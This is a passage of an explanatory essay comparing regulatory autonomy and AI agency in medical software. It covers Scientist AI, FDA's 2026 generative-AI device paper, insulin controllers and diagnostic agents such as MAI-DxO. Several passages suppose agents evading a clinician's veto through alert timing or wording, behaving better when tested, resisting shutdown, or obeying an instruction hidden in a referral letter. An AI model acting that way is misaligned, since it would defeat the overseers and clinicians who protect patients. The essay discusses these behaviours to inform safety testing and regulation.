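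The retinal program fits Drexler's description of a service quite well. The weakness of his view is that people can connect services. A language-model agent that books appointments and sends reminders could use the retinal program as a tool, and the combined system might have considerable agency even though the retinal program hadn't changed. Outside medicine, the market has gone largely as Gwern expected. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that the leading AI companies increasingly focus on general-purpose agents.

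### Scientist AI

Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a powerful system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and can be stated briefly. This averaging is meant to avoid overconfidence. If two theories are equally good and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system should report a substantial risk instead of picking one theory.

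Bengio and colleagues base the design on three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions available to a system, goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is its knowledge and ability to reason. The design limits the first two while pursuing the third, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* (2026). IDx-DR has little of any of the three, and Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all of them to pose the dangers they describe.

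Their account of goal-directedness has a surprising consequence for diagnostic software. A classifier trained with log likelihood, which rewards it for reporting accurate probabilities, is not goal-directed. One whose training artificially puts extra weight on one class does have a preference. Suppose a patient has an 8% chance of disease. The first kind of classifier should report 8%. If training counts each diseased case 19 times, the second kind should report

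(19 × 0.08) / (19 × 0.08 + 0.92) = 62%

Both programs refer the same patients if the first uses a threshold of 5% and the second uses 50%. It seems odd to say that only the second has a preference. But there is a practical reason to favour the first, because it keeps the value judgement out of the score and puts it in a threshold that anyone can inspect. Scientist AI applies the same separation on a much larger scale.

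The 2025 paper proposes several conditions to keep goals from emerging. The training objective should be isolated from the real world and have a single best solution, which leaves no room for a hidden agenda. The system should have no persistent memory in which to maintain a goal. It can also answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast, for example, would then leave out the effect of publishing it.

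The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops the first condition into "consequence-invariant" training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed dataset and the effects of its answers never influence its weights or the choice of its successors. The developers also label the data so that the system can distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A prediction that temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035 goes into the data as a claim with a source, and the predictor has to work out whether it is true. The predictor should also treat people's expressions of desire as facts about those people instead of adopting the desires.

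A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 3% with an answer and 1% without. The difference in log-odds is

ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.12

If the limit is 1, the system withholds the answer.

According to the paper's main theorem, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions. Serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not favor that pattern of errors. As a rough illustration, if harm required 40 independent errors to all be underestimates, and each was equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, the probability would be about one in a trillion.

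Real errors are often correlated. IDx-DR tends to miss the same patient repeatedly, and a flaw in Scientist AI's data could similarly affect thousands of answers. The theorem does not require errors to be independent, but it assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, which the paper argues for but does not prove. The paper also measures safety against what the data support, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could go undetected. It specifies what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm.

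The 2025 paper itself raises a more basic objection. A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and have another program carry out the answers. The whole system would then behave like an agent, even though the predictor had no goal. The paper proposes a guardrail at least as capable as the system it checks, along with laws and treaties. LawZero says that the 2026 safety case doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. It also says it is now researching such agents. This gives Gwern's argument some support, since even a project founded to avoid agents expects people to want them.

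It is also unclear whether the design will work at scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular domains. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. The project now has money to test the idea. Canada has committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

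A retinal program trained once on an archive of labelled photographs comes close to consequence-invariant training, but ordinary medical oversight would end that. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to judge a model by what happens to patients, and a company that kept whichever version prevented the most blindness would be selecting predictors for their consequences. This is worth doing for a network with two possible disease results and no memory, because patients benefit and the network has almost no means of exploiting the selection. It would be riskier for a language model that processes the whole medical record and may have information about how the company will evaluate it.

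## Where do the two ideas meet in clinical systems?

A language model that reads a patient's whole record can do much more than label an image, and regulators have begun to ask what it should be allowed to do. On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices built on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). The paper touches on both ideas compared here. FDA grades software by how independently the software acts, which is close to autonomy in the regulatory sense, and asks separately about systems that plan.

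FDA says its discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for everything in the paper. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

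### FDA's two axes

Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the framework's horizontal axis covers what the software does and its vertical axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the horizontal axis, with examples.

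| Position | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Informs without pointing to an action | A risk score for a future heart attack |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells the user what to do | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees |
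| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without supervision | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The consequence axis runs from limited to severe. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on this axis and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit is high, although both only provide information. Autonomous actions also differ on this axis, since prescribing antibiotics for strep throat carries less risk than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

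Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The comparison works only if the supervisor catches errors, but the axis records whether there is a supervisor, not how good the supervision is.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA thinks advice can become more directive by becoming more specific, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot might start with general facts and be giving instructions by the tenth message, so FDA is considering whole conversations as well as single answers. It also counts both sending too many people to hospital and sending too few as harms.

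Crowell & Moring count assigning a diagnosis as an action, like prescribing a drug. The paper doesn't cover IDx-DR because it isn't generative, but the program's positive message would fit two positions on the axis. "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected" assigns a diagnosis, so it is an action, while "refer to an eye care professional" is action-directing information. Neither position depends on how the program arrived at the message, so a fixed classifier could sit at the autonomous end of the axis without any ability to plan.

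### From a result to an automatic order

The systems below add progressively more to a classifier. The last column uses the four characteristics of agency from Chan and colleagues.

| What the designers add | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A result that counts by itself | IDx-DR, ChestLink | Directness of impact |
| An automatic order | Utah's prescription renewals | More directness |
| An action that proceeds unless stopped | Software at the AMA's Levels II and III | More directness, with a chance to intervene |
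| A closed loop | Automated insulin delivery | Goal-directedness, within a narrow range of actions |
| Open-ended planning | MAI-DxO, AMIE | Underspecification and planning |

A clinic could connect its retinal program to the appointment system, so that the program books a visit to an eye specialist after every positive result. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the program would book 182 visits, 95 of them for people without the disease, without a staff member deciding on any of them. The program would now affect patients more directly. It would also keep booking visits if the eye clinic had closed, because all the combined system does is book a visit whenever the score reaches the threshold.

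A similar connection could be far more dangerous with another classifier, even though the system would do no more planning and be no more goal-directed. For example, software that detects a blocked artery on a brain scan could start the order for a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding.

Utah began testing automatic prescription renewals in January 2026, through a state programme that relaxes some rules for AI companies. Software made by the company Doctronic asks the patient questions, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded drugs for pain and ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handled that class alone.

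Those 250 reviews are a sensible precaution, but they can't show that serious errors are rare. Even if doctors found no unsafe renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the usual 95% limit, 3 divided by the sample size), or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. Doctronic also said that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which means they differed in about four. But urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a long-term medicine, where the main danger is that something about the patient has changed since the last prescription.

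On the FDA's activity axis, a renewal without a doctor is a fully autonomous action. But in the safety sense, the software has less agency than "fully autonomous" suggests. It has some freedom in a conversation, but the conversation leads to one of two outcomes, and the software doesn't plan the patient's treatment.

### Actions that go ahead unless someone stops them

At the AMA's Levels II and III, the software's action proceeds unless a physician intervenes. This default changes how many errors get through, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong, and a doctor who reviews a wrong order catches the mistake 60% of the time. If every order needs approval, the doctor reviews all of them and 8 wrong ones go ahead. If orders proceed by default and the doctor opens only 30% of the alerts, about 16 wrong ones go ahead.

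The arrangement matters for AI safety because an agent pursuing a goal could have a reason to avoid interruption. It might send an alert when the doctor is likely to be asleep, or word it so reassuringly that nobody opens it. A program that sends alerts by a fixed rule doesn't adjust their timing or wording to avoid a veto. A veto therefore gives less protection against an agent than against a classifier with the same error rate, unless the developers keep the alerts outside the agent's control.

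### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is one of the clearest medical examples of software pursuing a target. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much can lower it dangerously. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, and a pump changes the dose. The dose affects later readings, so the system is a closed loop.

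A simplified controller might set the hourly dose with

u = u₀ + k(Ĝ − G*)

where u₀ is the patient's usual dose, Ĝ the glucose predicted for half an hour ahead, G* the target and k a number that determines how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose u₀ is 1 unit an hour, k is 0.01 and the target is 110 mg/dL. If glucose is 180 and rising by 1 a minute, the prediction is 210 and the dose goes up to 2 units an hour. If glucose is later 150 and falling by 3 a minute, the prediction is 60 and the dose drops to 0.5. Real controllers add safety limits and account for insulin that is still working in the body.

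Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested such a system in 168 people. They assigned 112 to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

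The controller has more agency than IDx-DR because it responds to the effects of its own actions. If some of the insulin leaks out, glucose stays high and the controller orders more insulin. But it only partly passes the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. If someone filled the pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, the controller would respond to the rising glucose by delivering more glucagon, like their thermostat with the rewired heater. It adapts to how strongly insulin works but has no way to represent that the drug might raise glucose instead of lowering it.

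Its range of actions is also very narrow. It can raise, lower or pause the dose, and in some systems give an extra one. It can't phone the patient, buy sugar or copy itself to another machine, so the worry that goal-directed systems will seek power barely applies. The ordinary dangers are still serious. One participant in the closed-loop group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by too little insulin, after the tube that delivers the insulin failed.

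### Systems that choose the next question or test

Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts from a short description of a patient and, as a doctor would, decides at each step whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. It uses a language model playing five roles, which include ranking the possible diagnoses, selecting tests and tracking the cost.

Selecting a test means choosing an action for its expected effect. If two diseases are equally likely, a highly accurate test does not help distinguish them when both would give the same result. A cheaper, less accurate test may be better if its results would differ. Because MAI-DxO selects tests, it has the goal-directedness and planning that IDx-DR lacks, and its users do not specify the steps.

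*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 80% correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 experienced doctors, and spent about 20% less on tests. A version configured for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing rare diseases without search engines or colleagues to consult. The cases included no healthy people, so the study can't show how often MAI-DxO would order needless tests or find a disease that isn't there.

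Google's AMIE conducts the conversation itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and chat by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Text chat suits a language model better than it does doctors, who normally see and examine their patients. The study shows that AMIE can choose useful questions, but it doesn't show that AMIE would be safe in a clinic.

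Both systems had almost no direct impact in these studies. MAI-DxO's test requests, for example, did not lead to tests on real patients. Both had more agency than the retinal screener on three of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, but less on directness of impact, which is what regulators usually mean by autonomy.

ARPA-H, a US government research agency, wants to combine planning with direct impact. Its ADVOCATE programme, announced in January 2026, aims to develop an AI agent that helps manage patients' heart disease around the clock, and to obtain FDA authorisation for it. The programme also calls for a second AI agent to supervise the first. In its paper, FDA asks whether supervisory agents could help monitor devices, and Hall Render note that FDA recognises such agents would need evaluation too.

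A second agent that supervises the first helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first agent makes a harmful error in 5% of cases. If the supervisor misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of all cases contain a harmful error that neither agent catches. If the two agents share a language model and the supervisor misses 60% of the errors, the figure is 3%. ADVOCATE is still a research programme, so it is evidence of what the government wants to build rather than of how well it works.

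### More general software, more human review

More general software doesn't necessarily have more autonomy in the regulatory sense. Aidoc and Cognita have built models that draft radiology reports and can describe many different findings, but they are designed so that a physician reviews each report before it counts. IDx-DR detects only one group of eye conditions and needs no human reader. A company that wants to make its product more autonomous might therefore do better to narrow what it covers.

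Testing explains much of this. A retinal program has two disease results, and researchers can count how often each is right. A report that states whether each of 20 findings is present has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, before counting differences in wording or in the location of a finding. Eglovitch quotes FDA's concern that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing. Until companies have a convincing substitute for that testing, a radiologist's review is a practical way to limit the damage from an unusual error.

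This generality doesn't make a drafting model an agent, since it can write a varied report without choosing any further scans.

Sources disagree about whether generative AI has reached the regulated market. MedTech Dive reports that no device on sale uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, points to an UpDoc program that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes the program as conversation on the outside and "a deterministic protocol on the inside", with clinicians supervising. If that description is right, the language model talks to patients while fixed rules determine the clinical action. The sources may disagree because they differ on whether the conversation counts as regulated use or only the clinical decision does.

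### FDA's questions about agents

FDA's paper has a separate section on agents, meaning generative systems that can plan and carry out multistep tasks, use external tools, or act over a sequence of steps. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asks whether these abilities, and the reduced opportunity for human review, call for additional evaluation or oversight. FDA also asks how a chain of related actions should affect the standard a device must meet. According to Covington, the paper doesn't propose a separate framework for agents.

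Many clinical agents may fall outside the FDA's authority. Hall Render gives care coordination, documentation and patient outreach as examples. An agent is more likely to count as a device if it takes a clinically significant action or controls another device. A language-model agent that changed an insulin pump's settings would probably count as one. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) singles out control of another device as a concern.

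This boundary follows the legal definition of a medical device and has little to do with agency. A clinic might use an agent to contact the 87 correctly referred patients from the earlier example, decide whom to call first, find transport and negotiate earlier appointments. The agent would be by far the most agentic software in the clinic, yet FDA might have no role in reviewing it, while the clinic's retinal program needs authorisation.

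### What should a planner have to pass?

Sensitivity and specificity suit a system that labels a fixed set of inputs, but a planning system chooses some of its own inputs, so two systems that reach the same diagnosis may have put the patient through very different tests. Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes, which would raise the completion rate, but an early mistake can also mislead them at every later step.

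The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how hospitals and licensing bodies assess doctors. It would begin with benchmarks, which are standard tests done away from patients, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover. The table shows those most relevant to a planner, with invented examples of failure.

| What the benchmark would test | Example of failure |
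|---|---|
| Planning within safe limits | The agent starts a treatment outside its intended use |
| Recognising errors from tools | It reads an empty reply from the laboratory system as a normal result |
| Asking a person before an irreversible step | It cancels a repeat prescription without approval |
| Staying in scope under manipulation | It obeys an instruction that someone hid in a referral letter |
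| Escalating as a situation develops | It goes on booking an appointment after the patient mentions chest pain |
| Consistency over repeated runs | It gives the same patient two incompatible plans |

These are good tests of competence, but the list omits some problems that worry AI safety researchers, such as an agent that behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Developers could check for this by hiding the signs of a test and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. They could also swap the effects of two commands, as in the clinic with the swapped messages, to see what the agent is trying to achieve, and interrupt it halfway through a task to see whether it stops.

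Clinical confirmation is also harder for agents. One of FDA's options is "shadow deployment", in which a device runs in a working clinic but has no effect on care. This works well for a classifier, because the photographs it reads would be the same even if clinicians used its output. An agent's next step, however, depends on the results of its earlier actions. If it orders a blood test that nobody carries out, it never gets the result, and researchers learn little from what it does next.

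Past medical records have a similar gap because they contain only the tests that doctors ordered. Nori and colleagues filled it by having another language model invent plausible results for tests missing from a case. That let MAI-DxO continue, but its performance depended partly on how realistic the invented results were. A good simulation can test many plans cheaply and safely, but before an agent acts alone, someone has to study it in a clinic where its actions have consequences and a doctor can intervene.

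The right comparison also depends on how people will use the device. The FDA's paper mentions comparing it with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA's paper also distinguishes how well a doctor and a device perform together from how well the device performs alone. A company that tested the two together could not use the result to justify removing the doctor.

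FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a question that Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) highlighted. Innolitics, which sells monitoring work, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of the software, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted, and that the trade would help companies' finances. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

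The argument is strongest for devices whose mistakes are visible and reversible. Monitoring detects a harmful action after it has affected a patient, and an agent with many tools can make kinds of mistakes nobody thought to monitor. A company could reduce that risk by giving the agent few tools at first and adding one at a time, which would also make failures easier to trace.

### What the comments asked for

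The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supported the two-axis framework but thought manufacturers and reviewers would place similar devices differently. IDx-DR's ambiguous position on the activity axis suggests that this concern is justified. The Chamber asked for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warned against sharp boundaries, because a company might design its product to fall just inside an easier category.

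The Chamber objected to treating software for patients as riskier just because patients use it. It wanted FDA to consider "the actual pathway from output to clinical action", including who reviews the output and how qualified they are. Considering this pathway is more informative than asking whether a human is involved, but it leaves out how the system chose the output, so it would describe a classifier's risks better than an agent's.

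The Chamber also disliked the word "competency" and preferred tests of specific tasks that don't imply a device has general, human-like ability. That warning is fair, because a doctor who passes an exam has usually learned many things the exam didn't cover, and people shouldn't assume the same of a language model.

Provider groups want developers rather than doctors to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is largely convincing for a locked retinal program, but with an agent, the hospital also makes important choices. For example, giving the agent access to the prescribing system creates dangers that the developer may never have tested.

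### What goes wrong when a rule uses one word

If a legislator worried about AI agents proposed that no "autonomous" AI may affect a patient without a clinician's approval, the rule would miss some of the systems that worry safety researchers, for the reasons shown in the table.

| System | Does a clinician check before it takes effect? | Does it select steps for their effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal screener | No | No |
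| Insulin controller | No | Yes, within a range of doses |
| Report-drafting model | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Agent whose final plan a doctor signs | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that changes medicines by itself | No | Yes |

The rule would stop the retinal screener from working as intended. It would also make automated insulin delivery impossible, since a sensor that reports every five minutes can prompt 288 decisions a day. But it would let an agent work through 40 steps, reading records, contacting other systems and deciding which tests to leave out, if a doctor signed the plan at the end. The signature would give patients some protection, although the doctor would see the recommendation more easily than the alternatives the agent had dropped.

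Software that supports a clinician can still cause harm. US law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation. One consideration, according to Arnold & Porter, is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This test is reasonable for a program that cites a guideline and three laboratory results, but a real review is much harder if the basis includes dozens of searches and intermediate conclusions.

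Calling both kinds of system "autonomous" can also lead to the wrong tests. A law that required every autonomous device to publish its sensitivity and specificity would suit IDx-DR but would allow an agent onto the market without anyone checking its plans. A law written for agents might require tests of whether software resists shutdown. A retinal screener could pass such a test easily, and its maker would do better to spend the money on finding cases the screener misses.

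Accident records would have a similar problem if a regulator filed a missed haemorrhage and an unauthorised prescription together under "autonomous AI error". The total would be hard to act on, because the missed haemorrhage might call for a new threshold or better photographs, and the prescription for fewer permissions.

Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft PATIENT AI Act that would specify which health AI products fall under FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that comments are open until 1 December. The committee says the division would put higher-risk tools under stricter scrutiny. To do that well, the bill would need to classify tools both by whether a clinician checks an output before it takes effect and by whether the software chooses its own steps towards a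 goal.

FDA asks about both ideas in its paper, but its vocabulary could cause confusion. "Fully autonomous" is the end of the activity axis, which an insulin controller or even a simple automatic order could reach if it used generative AI. In its questions about agents, FDA also uses autonomy as a factor in how strictly to evaluate planning systems. If FDA keeps using the word for both in later guidance, it will need to state which tests apply to software that acts without supervision and which apply only to software that plans.
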